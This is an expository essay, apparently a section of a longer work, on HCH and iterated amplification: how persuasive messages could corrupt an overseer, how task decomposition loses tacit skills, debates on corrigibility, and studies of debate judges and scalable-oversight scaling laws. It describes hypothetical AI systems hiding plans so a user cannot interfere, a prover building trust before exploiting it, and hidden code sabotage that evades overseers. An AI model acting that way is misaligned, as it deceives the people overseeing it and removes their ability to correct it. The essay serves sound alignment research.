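Christiano's figure of 10⁸ depends on a careful reader being able to resist a short message. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments on how far conversations change people's minds, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The median conversation took 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

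The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament. They also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and could win up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

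The second experiment is the closest to an input limit. The AI systems normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues limited some of them to 55 words after a delay of 92 seconds, which was about the length and speed of the debaters' messages. These AI systems' lead over 43 debaters, who had since practised against the AI that beat them, fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable factual claims, which closely predicted persuasion across all groups, fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false, and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones.

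So restricting what people read makes them harder to persuade, though the experiment changed length and speed together and can't separate their effects. The restriction didn't make people safe, since the slowed systems still moved opinions by almost ten points. A 55-word message is also longer than the 38 words that correspond to 10³⁰ inputs, and participants read about six such messages. The experiment therefore tested a looser limit than the one Christiano already considered unsafe, and it provides no evidence about a ten-word limit.

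Moving an average opinion by ten points is also far less than an attack on an overseer has to do, which is to make him reliably abandon what he is trying to do. The participants only had to think a little better of a policy, and they had no particular reason to be on their guard. Christiano's overseer knows that some messages may be attacks, and he can ask other copies to check a claim before he accepts it. The experts in the study were all persuaders, so the results don't show how hard it is to persuade a world-champion debater. In a separate experiment, people who talked to an AI system gave 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than people who talked to professional fundraisers, but giving away part of a small bonus is much easier than betraying one's own project.

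Other differences favour the attacker. The AI systems in the study argued with strangers and had only one conversation with them. An attacker of HCH faces the same person at every node, and with an accurate model of him could privately test millions of messages before sending one that works. The message doesn't have to be an argument, and it only has to work on Hugh, even if it would fail on almost everyone else and so be useless in an election.

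When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the study's participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading over months is little help in HCH, because the persuasion has to last only until a copy of Hugh sends his reply.

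## What a node that follows rules can no longer do

An input limit keeps attacks away from each copy of Hugh, but it also keeps him from using some of his abilities. Wei Dai's standard example was translation. A fluent speaker of French and English reads a sentence, and the translation comes to mind. The speaker learned this from many thousands of examples and can't write down what they learned, so they can only use the skill by reading the sentence.

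The French sentence "Il m'a posé un lapin" means "He stood me up", but its literal meaning is roughly "He put a rabbit to me". A translator who sees the whole sentence will recognize the idiom. But a copy who receives only the word "lapin" will reply "rabbit", another will translate "posé" just as literally, and the copy who combines their replies has no reason to suspect that the sentence is about a missed appointment.

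Christiano proposed to break tasks down anyway. He accepted that translations would get worse, and that after enough rounds of amplification the system might know no French and be able only to recommend a dictionary. He called the person at such a node an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries.

Christiano thought this loss might be acceptable if the tree could still learn to use knowledge from outside. It could hire a translator or study a large collection of translated sentences, and store what it learned. The copies then wouldn't need to know French, but they would need a good way to decide whom to ask and how far to trust the reply. A hired translator who reads a whole document can still fall for an attack in it and pass the attack back to the tree. Christiano claimed only that this danger might now be separate from the problem of training the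 system.

In the discussion of *Prize for probable problems*, Wei Dai objected that a competitor could use the same method without cutting tasks so small, and would get better translations. It seemed to him that a system could be aligned or match the best performance, but not both. Christiano replied that he was trying to match only particular techniques, mainly reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), rather than every way of gaining ability. He compared learning from people whom an input might corrupt to learning from an alien message, where somebody has to deal with the danger by studying the source. He conceded that if humans are such a source, it was slightly misleading to promise alignment without a loss of performance.

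This defence works better for translating French than for making judgments. Any competent translator will do, but if Hugh can't explain how he judges when a saving justifies a risky tunnel, a tree that relies on someone else's judgment no longer gives Hugh's answer.

### Translating from the parts

Christiano also thought the tree could recover much of the skill on its own. In the thread under Wei Dai's post *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), he sketched a method that first works out what a sentence means and then looks for words with that meaning in the other language. A copy considers every way to cut the sentence in two. For each cut, he asks what each part could plausibly mean, which pairs of meanings fit together, and how plausible each combination is. Other copies do the same with each part. They can also ask whether a phrase is likely to be an idiom, or how it is used in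 a database of sentences. If a copy asks about "posé un lapin" as a unit, the translation no longer mentions a rabbit.

Wei Dai suggested trying this on an ambiguous 20-word sentence saying that "some of the undisciplined children" in a class couldn't sit still for long. The obvious reading is about some members of an undisciplined group. Christiano took the other reading to be that the undisciplined children in general tended to have trouble sitting still. He thought the tree would find this second reading only by searching a very large database or by going through similar meanings that a writer might have confused with the first.

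He acknowledged that the whole tree would be exponentially slow. If the copies try every cut and never reuse an answer, a sentence of n words requires 3ⁿ⁻¹ questions about the meaning of a phrase. For 20 words that is about 1.16 billion, slightly more than the total number of calls in cousin_it's tree. But a 20-word sentence contains only 210 runs of consecutive words, so a system that stored its answers would need to interpret 210 phrases, though it would also have to judge how their meanings combine.

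Possible gaps in the copies' knowledge are therefore a bigger difficulty than speed. Wei Dai asked what would happen if the copies lacked a concept from linguistics, such as implicature (what a speaker suggests without stating it). For example, "Some of the children passed" suggests that others failed. A fluent reader notices this without having heard of implicature, but copies who work from explicit rules need a rule for it, and linguists may not have discovered all the rules.

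Mistakes are also hard to trace. A programmer debugging translation software can look at an intermediate result and notice that it sounds wrong, but the copies in a limited tree can't judge by ear. Saunders suggested starting from a corrected translation and working backwards, with each copy asking how the replies he received would have to change. Wei Dai doubted this would be practical if two large subtrees had weighed two readings of a sentence and the wrong reading had won. Christiano expected to add the corrected example to a store of experiences that later decisions could draw on, rather than repair trees this way.

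For a trained system, the parts of a task may also be harder to learn than the whole. Machine learning can produce a good translator from sentences paired with their translations, but Wei Dai knew of no system that had learned to apply linguistics well enough to translate as well. He also pointed out that an ordinary system can predict a property of a molecule by finding a pattern in the data, while a tree might have to simulate the quantum mechanics. Christiano agreed that amplification works only if learning all the subtasks isn't much harder than learning the task. He was willing to let the tree use patterns that work for no known reason, but then somebody has to show that using them is safe.

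### Arguing down to a pixel

Seeing is another skill that people can't explain. Christiano had played three rounds of a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving, who was working on debate as a way to supervise AI systems. In the game, two debaters try to convince a judge about what a picture shows. One might claim that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, and support this with a simpler claim, for instance that two lines meeting at 60 degrees roughly separate the left ear from the background. If the debaters end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that a tree can classify pictures by following the same claims in reverse, from the pixels up to the cat.

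*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) reports a test of debate between machines, using images of handwritten digits and a trained classifier as the judge. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. When two competing agents chose the six pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. OpenAI also made a prototype website where people could play a similar game with images of cats and dogs. In that game, each debater can reveal one pixel and may lie about everything else.

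By Saunders's conversion, six pixels in 16 shades of grey are also about as much as a limit of 10⁸ inputs allows. The experiment shows that a judge can do well with so little if somebody who has seen the whole picture chooses what to show. Nobody in an HCH tree has seen the whole picture. In a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, two debaters can get down to one pixel in 16 steps if each step halves the area in dispute. Without such help, the copies have to start from all 65,536 pixels and work out which pixels form a line and which lines form an ear. HCH has plenty of labour, so this may be possible, but the game doesn't test it.

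The game also does not cover distinctions that people can make but not describe. Wei Dai asked Christiano to replace the cat and the dog with two people who look alike. Their friends can tell them apart from a photograph but may be unable to say how. An honest debater could then say which person the picture shows but have no simpler claim to support it. Three rounds about cats suggest, at most, that people can break down a visual judgment when they know what they based it on.

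### A small core for reasoning

Losing French or the ability to recognize faces would matter less if the tree could rebuild such skills when needed. That depends on whether impoverished nodes are still universal, or whether every group of them gets stuck somewhere. Even a group that is universal in Christiano's sense couldn't answer everything, because it would still lack knowledge, including knowledge that individual people have.

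If these nodes are universal, the simple queries they can handle form what Christiano called a "core" for reasoning. Somebody could record a person's response to each query in a lookup table, and using the table enough times would produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. If humans are universal, some core must exist, because the set of all questions a human can articulate in a lifetime would be one. But nobody has found a core small enough to check for attacks.

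Langlois argues that the copies could carry out any computation, but a core is universal only if the copies can also find their own methods. A computer can run any chess program, but somebody has to write the program first. So the table must have useful responses to questions like "How should we approach this?".

One method they could find is search. Wei Dai doubted that a tree could reproduce creative insight, in which a solution suddenly occurs to someone after months of thought, because people don't know how their own insights come about. If the solution is a string of 20 zeros and ones, trying every string takes up to about a million attempts. Saunders proposed training the system on shorter strings first, so that it learns to estimate how likely a given beginning is to lead to a solution. With perfect estimates, the system would need only 20 choices, though with useless ones it might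 still try all million strings. Christiano compared this to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that explores a small part of the possible moves, trains a model to imitate the result, and uses the model to search deeper.

Wei Dai objected that a shortcut learned on short strings may not take the form of such an estimate. The copies also can't inspect what they've learned and adapt it to longer strings. Saunders thought the tree could lose some shortcuts as long as it kept enough to search a little deeper each round, but he wasn't sure this solved the whole problem.

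Christiano thought that if amplification works well, there is about a 50 per cent chance that it uses an explicit core that researchers understand, and that otherwise it uses a messy one learned from humans. On these odds, someone who gives amplification a 20 per cent chance of working should give an explicit core only 10 per cent. Christiano expected the core to capture how people work out answers to philosophical questions, such as which theory of rational decision is correct, rather than the answers themselves. An explicit core would be much easier to analyse, and perhaps to verify, than a messy one, which would leave Alice's team knowing what the table contains but not why it works.

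### Two questions that go wrong together

Even a capable core can be unsafe. Christiano gives the example of asking for the user's values and then for the best action by those values. Suppose the user is the mayor who has to choose between the two transit designs. One copy answers the first question with an honest description of the mayor's values, but leaves out her fondness for an old street market. Another answers the second question by looking for the plan that scores highest by this description. He recommends digging through the market and announcing the route only after the city has signed the contracts, because the mayor might otherwise interfere and lower the score.

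Both copies answered the question they were given, but the second question gives its recipient no reason to ask the mayor whether the description is right, and some reason to keep her from correcting it.

Saunders wondered whether this happens only when the second copy has a better model of the user than the first, so that he can foresee her objection. If so, it might be enough to give both copies the same model, or to have the second one optimise less hard. Christiano disagreed. He thought the second question could never be reliably corrigible, even with a very good model and very mild optimisation. The copy should instead ask what he should do, given that V is his best guess about the user's values.

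An invented calculation illustrates the difference. The copy is 90 per cent sure that the mayor would prefer design A. Choosing the design she prefers is worth 10, choosing the other is worth nothing, and asking her first subtracts 0.5 from the total.

| How the copy treats V | Act now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| As a fixed standard that favours A | 10 | 9.5 |
| As an uncertain standard with no link to the mayor | 9 | 8.5 |
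| As a guess about what the mayor wants | 9 | 9.5 |

Wei Dai had assumed that any sensible description of values would include uncertainty, and that the second question would take it into account. Christiano answered in the same thread that uncertainty isn't enough, because the copy must also know that V is supposed to describe this user's values. Otherwise the copy doesn't know that the user's reply is evidence about V, and asking her looks like a waste of time.

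Even the copy in the last row asks only when asking is worth more than acting now. If he were 99 per cent sure, acting now would be worth 9.9 and he wouldn't ask. To stay corrigible, he must also leave the mayor able to stop him. Christiano said that when someone planning backwards from a goal reaches a step like making sure "this meddlesome human" can't interfere, they should notice that the step is bad.

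Copies who have never heard of the mayor need the same caution. In Christiano's example, a copy shouldn't simply ask for the fastest way to make the user toast. It could ask for the fastest corrigible way, or for a fast way and its pros and cons, as long as whoever devises the method weighs those pros and cons while devising it.

A manual would therefore have to tell Bob to label every description of values as a guess and say whose values it describes. It would have to replace "What is best by V?" with a question about what to do in light of V. It would also have to tell him to look for drawbacks while he is still looking for a method, and he would need a way to recognise steps that hide information from the user or make the system harder to stop. The first rule fits easily within an input limit, because a standard phrase that appears in every message adds nothing to the number of possible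 messages. Recognising a dangerous step is much harder for someone who sees only six words of a plan.

Christiano admitted that he didn't know exactly what the person at a node should do to be corrigible. In his entry for *Prize for probable problems*, Langlois doubted that anyone could write the rules down formally. He thought that doing so would be as hard as writing them for an ordinary computer, and that asking people just to do their best without such rules would be very risky.

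### Corrigibility in small pieces

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai went further and questioned whether a person's corrigibility survives decomposition at all. Christiano awarded the post and the discussion around it $5,000, half of the prize money.

The argument extends from translation to helpfulness. When Wei Dai tried to describe how he acts corrigibly, he found that he builds a model of the user from everything he knows about them and about people in general, and uses it to interpret the request. He then looks for an action that balances the request against the user's values and, above all, keeps the user in control. Much of this depends on knowledge and judgment that he can't put into words. If no copy sees the whole request with its context, none of them can apply that knowledge, and the resulting assistant takes everything literally and doesn't notice ambiguity.

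Wei Dai considered whether the tree could learn what "being helpful" involves from outside sources, as Christiano had proposed for translation. It could study texts and recordings or question people. But showing people long inputs may corrupt them, and the tree would then learn a corrupted idea of helpfulness, while short inputs won't bring out everything they know. Wei Dai also asked what the tree would add, since ordinary machine learning could study the same sources directly. He concluded that corrigibility can't be learned safely, at least not in a way that was clear to him.

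Much of the disagreement was about the meaning of "corrigible". Wei Dai's example was an AI system that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into the user's bank, not knowing that the user would think this wrong. Christiano called that a failure of competence, which a reasonably able system would probably avoid. He would call the system incorrigible if it hid the theft to escape correction. He hoped for a core that would avoid harmful optimisation as the tree grows, and would get better at modelling users and noticing ambiguity along the way, so the copies wouldn't need to understand people well from the start.

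Wei Dai replied that he had seriously misunderstood the term, but pointed out that Christiano's post *Corrigibility* had included helping users to clarify their preferences, which seems to require understanding them about as well as a person would. Christiano said he had meant helping to the best of the system's abilities. He called Wei Dai's post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his approach. The same month, Armstrong (2018) argued in *The limits of corrigibility* that a strong form of corrigibility makes no sense without a full understanding of human values, and is redundant once a system has that understanding. Christiano replied that if a useful concept exists, nobody has pinned it down yet.

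The narrower meaning weakens Wei Dai's conclusion but leaves a practical problem. Saunders distinguished "intent corrigibility", not working against the user, from "consequence corrigibility", being competent enough to leave the user in control. He thought nodes with very limited inputs could have the first without the second, and nodes with more information could have the second without the first. He didn't know whether any setting in between provides enough of both. Another participant, zhukeepa, feared that well-meaning assistants who don't share a person's unspoken understanding would make catastrophic mistakes. Christiano expected such mistakes to be rare. He argued that it takes little sophistication to see that an agreement binding all of one's future behaviour is important, even if judging the agreement itself takes a lot.

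Saunders relied on the manual to make up for lost tacit knowledge, since its writers could spend years working out how requests go wrong when they are split up. Wei Dai replied that if Bob can't use his own understanding of people, the researchers have to write explicit instructions for modelling a user, which Bob carries out like a "human transistor", so they might as well give the instructions to a computer. Christiano thought amplification would still be useful, because it could turn an algorithm that is far too slow to run into a fast trained model. A person working on small inputs can still do more than hand-written code. But he agreed that a small core can't reliably detect ambiguities.

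*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) makes the narrow meaning of corrigibility more precise. It describes a way to change nearly any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates through designated channels, without a loss of performance. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent an update at no cost, and receives that reward when it accepts the update, so it gains nothing by resisting. This addresses Christiano's worry about systems that avoid correction. It doesn't help a copy who has misread a request and sees nothing to correct, and it applies to agents with a stated goal, while HCH has no stated goal.

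### Reasoning that no longer comes from people

People had described Christiano's approach as AI learning to reason from humans. Saunders concluded from these discussions that, with strict input limits, it was more accurate to say that humans work out how to reason explicitly and the AI then learns from that reasoning. Each copy is still a person, but he can't use the part of his thinking that depends on seeing the whole problem.

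This removes one reason that Saunders, citing Daniel Dewey, had given for optimism about copies without strict input limits. A system that thinks as people do should apply common sense about human motives and find solutions that people can understand, with fewer surprises. A tree that recognises a cat by comparing thousands of angles may get the right answer, but nobody can assume that it will fail in the ways a person would. Saunders became more nervous about Christiano's approach once he understood that it relied on strict limits.

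His conclusion is convincing for the strictest limits, where a lookup table could replace Bob without changing any answer, but it doesn't apply to every node with a manual. If Bob follows written rules but may read the whole request, he can still notice that a sentence is ambiguous or sense that the mayor won't like a plan. He loses these abilities mainly when the designer doesn't let him read the whole request because it could contain an attack.

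## How able and how well prepared the copied person must be

Once a copy may read the whole request and use his own judgment, much depends on who he is. Christiano has described the right person differently at different times. In the original HCH post, he hoped for someone "suitably prudent and wise". In *universality and security amplification*, he estimated that 10⁸ queries are safe, assuming the person is a briefed futurist or AI researcher, because the simplest successful attack varies from person to person. But in a later question-and-answer thread, he wrote that the people don't need to be "super creative or wise".

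These statements are partly about different jobs. The remark about prudence and wisdom concerned systems that approximate HCH. In one such system, max-HCH, a learning algorithm looks for outputs that a human will rate highly, and the human can consult the same system before rating them. Christiano thought max-HCH could probably be as capable as the algorithm inside it, but doubted this for versions that only predict what the human would say. The human in max-HCH has to recognise a good transit plan rather than invent one. Doing so while the algorithm searches for whatever gets a high rating takes prudence more than creativity.

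In the later thread, Christiano pictured an organisation in which researchers hire people to answer questions, then coach them, monitor their work and discuss difficult cases with them. These people help to build a process that responds properly to evidence, and the process makes most of the value judgments. He thought most of their errors would do little damage, but he worried that a model might produce outputs so heavily optimised that people who read them start to behave badly. He expected such outputs to be hard for anyone to handle, so choosing a wiser person wouldn't help much.

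The person questioning him replied that every free-text answer involves a value judgment. The questioner also described a danger that grows with the person's concern for the world. Someone with an enormous tree to use may see that other information would do more good than the answer to the question. If they answer only to avoid being thrown off the project, they are hiding what they want, and a model trained on their answers might learn to do the same. A copy with narrower interests would just estimate the cost of the tunnel.

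A high standard also makes training slow. HCH needs only one suitable person because it can copy them without limit, but iterated amplification needs real answers from that person, and 6,000 one-hour calls would take three years of full-time work. If a much lower standard is enough, many people could share the work, though their values would differ.

### Two billion years of thought

Alex Zhu (2018) presents the case for a lower standard in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. According to the FAQ, Christiano thinks that most humans above some threshold of intelligence can reason their way to everything given enough time, and that chimpanzees can't. On this view, every difficult insight is a chain of easier ones, so someone just above the threshold will get there even if they need far longer than a genius.

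Zhu illustrates this with Fermat's last theorem, which says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. He supposes that a person with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years. He also supposes that someone 20 points lower on the scale needs 100 years to make the progress that the more intelligent person makes in one. Three such steps lead from 180 down to 120, so a person with an IQ of 120 would need

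2,000 × 100³ = 2 billion years.

Cousin_it's tree contains about 3 million years of work, which is too little by a factor of roughly 650. Each extra level multiplies the work by ten, so three more levels would be enough. The difference of 60 IQ points corresponds to a factor of a million, so making up for it would take six levels if only the amount of labour mattered.

The exact exchange rate hardly affects this argument. If the factor for each step down were 10,000 instead of 100, the tree would need six more levels. The argument fails only if some step has no exchange rate, because a person with an IQ of 140 can grasp something that a person with an IQ of 120 never will. Zhu's example assumes that this doesn't happen above the threshold, so it isn't evidence for the threshold. One piece of support he offers is that people with IQs below 180 made most of the progress in mathematics. That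 is a reason to believe in groups of very able people, but it is weaker evidence about people with an IQ of 120.

His example also describes a single person who remembers everything he has learned, while the copies in a tree forget everything at the end of each call. Zhu concedes that ordinary HCH would find it hard to build a rocket if the person doesn't know calculus. His answer is strong HCH, in which the copies can talk to one another directly and write to a shared memory. Knowledge then accumulates in the memory, and the people work on it like ants in a colony. Zhu says he is still somewhat confused about how this would work in detail.

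A simple calculation shows how a threshold could arise. Suppose each copy answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, a figure Zhu uses in another context, and the copies err independently. A majority of eleven copies is then right 98.8 per cent of the time. If each copy is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right only 25 per cent of the time. Adding copies therefore makes the majority more accurate if each copy is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time, unless somebody knows to reverse the verdict. This does not apply to misconceptions that every copy shares.

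### Ramanujan and the row of houses

Zhu has also argued for the opposing view, that some insights may need one exceptional mind. His example is Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician famous for solving problems in apparent flashes of insight. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* includes a story about a puzzle set on a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the whole class of such problems. He said he had known the form of the answer as soon as he heard the question.

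The two sums are equal when

x² = n(n + 1)/2.

Writing y for 2n + 1 and z for 2x turns this into

y² − 2z² = 1,

which is a case of Pell's equation. Its solutions appear among the fractions y/z that one gets by cutting off the continued fraction for √2 at different points: 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on. The last of these gives n = 288 and x = 204, which is the only solution in the required range.

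Zhu's question depends on ascription universality, a concept from Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality*. A question-answering system has this property if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Christiano believes the safety of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH is ascription universal. If HCH supervises a model that knows something HCH can't find out, HCH may not notice when the model uses that knowledge against the user. An ascription-universal HCH would have to know whatever an AI theorem-prover knows, even if the prover reasons the way Ramanujan did.

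Zhu saw no reason to expect this. Splitting an argument into explicit steps is enough to check Ramanujan's results, and later mathematicians have confirmed most of them. But Zhu knew of no later mathematician who had reasoned in Ramanujan's style, and he doubted that explicit steps could reproduce the intuitions behind the results.

One commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* replied that the flashes of insight are exaggerated. The commenter thought an experienced mathematician could see Pell's equation in the house puzzle within 60 seconds, then think of continued fractions almost immediately, because the connection is standard. Ramanujan had worked on continued fractions for years. He also famously remarked that 1729, the number of a taxi, is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways, but he had written this in a notebook before he came to Cambridge.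 Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in the notebooks from that earlier period, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step. The commenter concluded that anyone who can imitate today's winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, should be able to imitate Ramanujan.

That makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but the standard is still very high. The commenter explains his speed by hundreds or thousands of hours of practice in one field, which a copy can't fit into a one-day call. Whether a tree of ordinary people could replace this practice depends on the problem. For the house puzzle it easily could, since copies who know only arithmetic can try all 451 values of n. If they also try smaller values, they get the list 1, 8, 49, 288. One of them may then notice that each number from the third onwards is six times the previous number, minus the one before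 that, plus two, and other copies can look for a proof. Most of Ramanujan's theorems don't have such a short list of candidates to try.

Another commenter accepted that HCH might work out how the theorem-prover reasons, but questioned how many calls that would take. Christiano had assumed that HCH with a budget of kN, for some small k, would have all the knowledge contained in any computation it could simulate with a budget of N. If N is a million calls and k is ten, HCH gets ten million calls. But understanding a tangled algorithm may require new theory, and if the number of calls needed grows with the square of N, HCH needs a trillion. A weaker proposal in the thread was to reject any computation that HCH can't understand within kN steps. That would keep HCH safe from a Ramanujan-like prover, but HCH would have to give up the prover's theorems.

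HCH might also trust the prover without reproducing its reasoning, because the prover's earlier claims turned out to be true. In a later discussion of Zhu's question, someone pointed out that a prover with aims of its own could state only truths until people trusted it and then exploit their trust. A good record can't rule this out, so HCH would still have to find out what happens inside the prover.

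### What training can supply

A designer can get more knowledge, more skill at decomposition, and more resistance to error and manipulation by choosing an able person. Training can replace selection more effectively for some of these qualities than for others.

Knowledge is the easiest to supply. If Hugh studies for a year before anyone copies him, all 1.1 billion calls in cousin_it's tree start with what he has learned. Cousin_it's objection that a day is too short for learning calculus doesn't apply to someone who already knows it. But Hugh can't study in advance what his copies have yet to discover. If copies near the top of the tree develop a new branch of mathematics, the copies below them see it for the first time when their call begins. Then Hugh's learning speed matters, and training may not change that much. If he can take in a problem in five minutes instead of ten, a 15-minute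 call leaves him ten minutes to work on it instead of five, and the job needs half as many calls.

Skill at decomposition is rarer, or at least harder to identify. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* includes the question of how to find people "besides Paul" who can break tasks down. Zhu answered that if Ought's experiments succeeded, there would be many public examples to learn from. Ought's staff expected their participants to improve with practice, and the relay programmers gradually learned to leave better tasks for the next player. These are impressions, though, from people who had only a few hours of practice. A manual can teach some of the skill, but the person still has to recognise which rule fits a question that nobody foresaw.

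Training can also prepare Hugh for attacks that are already known. In *universality and security amplification*, Christiano suggests that testers could mix trial attacks into the ordinary questions people answer to produce training data. Hugh would then get used to meeting attacks during routine work, and his supervisors would find out which ones he misses.

Persuasion without an attacker may be harder to train against. Zhu worries that an assistant could accidentally lead someone to a terrible conclusion through steps the person approves one by one. He calls this potentially severe, but thinks the more rational people are, the fewer conclusions they can reach this way. Some people may even have passed a "rationality threshold", above which they end up with only correct beliefs if they think for a long time and nobody is trying to mislead them.

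This threshold concerns safety, while the one in the Fermat's theorem example concerns competence, so a person could pass one without the other. A brilliant mathematician may follow a clever argument to an appalling conclusion that a less brilliant colleague would reject immediately. Zhu offers no test for the rationality threshold, and one would be difficult to design because it would have to show what a person believes after far more thought than any candidate has time for.

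### Judges who already have an opinion

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) that such questions call for experiments on people. They wanted to know how well people judge debates between AI systems, whether researchers can tell good judges from bad ones, and whether training makes people better judges.

In later studies of human judges, non-experts who had followed a debate answered up to 88 per cent of difficult reading comprehension questions correctly, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). But these studies had largely ignored what judges already believed, so Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States from a pool of 650. Half had mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus.

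The participants judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. The claims were drawn from 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts over three rounds, and the participant could question them. For comparison, participants also had sessions with a single GPT-4o adviser, which argued for the correct verdict half the time and the incorrect one otherwise. There were 448 sessions of each kind, each lasting about 11 minutes. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts before and after the sessions.

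| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

Debate improved both groups by about seven points. The gains reported in the paper's summary, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the differences between the final scores with debate and with a single adviser. The difference for sceptics could easily be due to chance. The statistical test of whether debate makes prior beliefs matter less was also inconclusive.

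The sessions with a single adviser are more worrying for HCH. In 140 of them, the participant started with the right verdict and the adviser argued for the wrong one. Only 49 per cent of these participants ended with the right verdict. The figure was 40 per cent for mainstream judges and 61 per cent for sceptics, so people whose general views agreed with the science were, if anything, easier to talk out of a correct answer. General knowledge of a subject doesn't seem to protect people from a confident argument about a particular claim.

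Participants were also too sure of themselves. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Participants scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with one adviser. Always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25, so participants who heard a single adviser would have scored better by doing that. A copy who passes such confidence up the tree would mislead the copy above him even when he reports it honestly.

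The researchers chose participants by their beliefs and didn't compare trained judges with untrained ones, so the study doesn't answer Irving and Askell's question about training. They also tested AI systems as judges. GPT-4o with no special instructions gave the right answer after 69.8 per cent of debates, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B after 70.7 per cent. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 78.5 per cent when it and the debaters had the same profile of a participant's background and beliefs.

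But a more accurate judge isn't necessarily a better imitation of the person. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judges on 67.9 per cent of claims without a profile and on 66.1 per cent with one. Two judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time would agree on 58 per cent of claims even if their errors were independent. The profile therefore made the verdicts more accurate but no closer to those of the people it described, and HCH requires the person's own answers.

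### How much a more able overseer helps

The equal scores of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B suggest that extra ability may sometimes not help a judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this more systematically in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using only AI systems. They set overseers against opponents in four games and rated both sides with the Elo system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games out of eleven. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

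They propose that skill at a game depends on general ability g in three stretches. Below some level g₁, a player is too weak for the game and small improvements make no difference. Above a higher level g₂, the player has mastered it and further ability adds nothing. Between the two, skill rises in a straight line:

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁),

where E₁ is the skill of the weakest players and α measures how much general ability helps. In a simple counting game with a known best strategy, AI systems roughly followed this pattern.

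The threshold view of HCH also holds that a person below a certain level of ability is no use. It claims that above that level, a larger tree can make up for lower ability. Engels and colleagues didn't test this claim, because their overseers couldn't split the work among copies. They measured how much difference ability makes when the amount of labour is fixed.

The effect of ability depended on the task. In debates on three of four sets of questions, more able judges did better, while more able debaters were no more successful at misleading them. On the fourth set, ability made little difference to either side. In another game, the overseer had to find sabotage hidden in a computer program. More able overseers were only slightly better at this, but more able opponents won much more often because more of their sabotaged programs worked. Their sabotage was no harder to spot.

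Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight succeeds when a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, up to a system 400 points above the first overseer. For debate, the estimate is 51.7 per cent even with the best number of steps, compared with 50 per cent for a judge who picks a side at random. For the other three games, it is between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent. These figures are extrapolations from fitted lines, and the opponents were models the researchers had told to deceive. Inside HCH, nobody has to oversee a more able colleague, because every copy is the same person. The problem arises in iterated amplification if the model in training becomes more able than the people and models checking it.

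Judging a debate is also only part of what a copy does at a node. Like a judge, a copy has to decide quickly whether to believe others who have seen more of the evidence. But a copy also has to think of the subquestions and combine the replies into his own answer, whereas a judge only chooses between two answers prepared by someone else. The experiments with judges therefore provide almost no evidence about skill at decomposition.

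A copy also usually gets one reply to each subquestion, which is closer to having a single adviser than to hearing a debate. His adviser is a copy of himself who is trying to help, so he should meet fewer deliberately misleading arguments than the participants did. But when a reply is wrong, nobody presents the other side unless he asks for it. A well-prepared person could routinely ask two copies to argue for opposite answers when much depends on the reply. That takes more calls and more of his time, and both copies will overlook whatever Hugh doesn't know.

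## Copies of one person or a mix of people

Christiano's definition puts one person at every node, so copies of Hugh who argue opposite sides of a question still share his misconceptions. A designer could instead choose a different person depending on the question, so that an engineer estimates the tunnel's cost and an economist evaluates the savings. The HCH equation would still have exactly one solution, as long as the questions keep getting smaller. Whether a mix of people gives better answers depends on what copies gain from being alike and how often they make the same mistakes.

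### What copies know about one another

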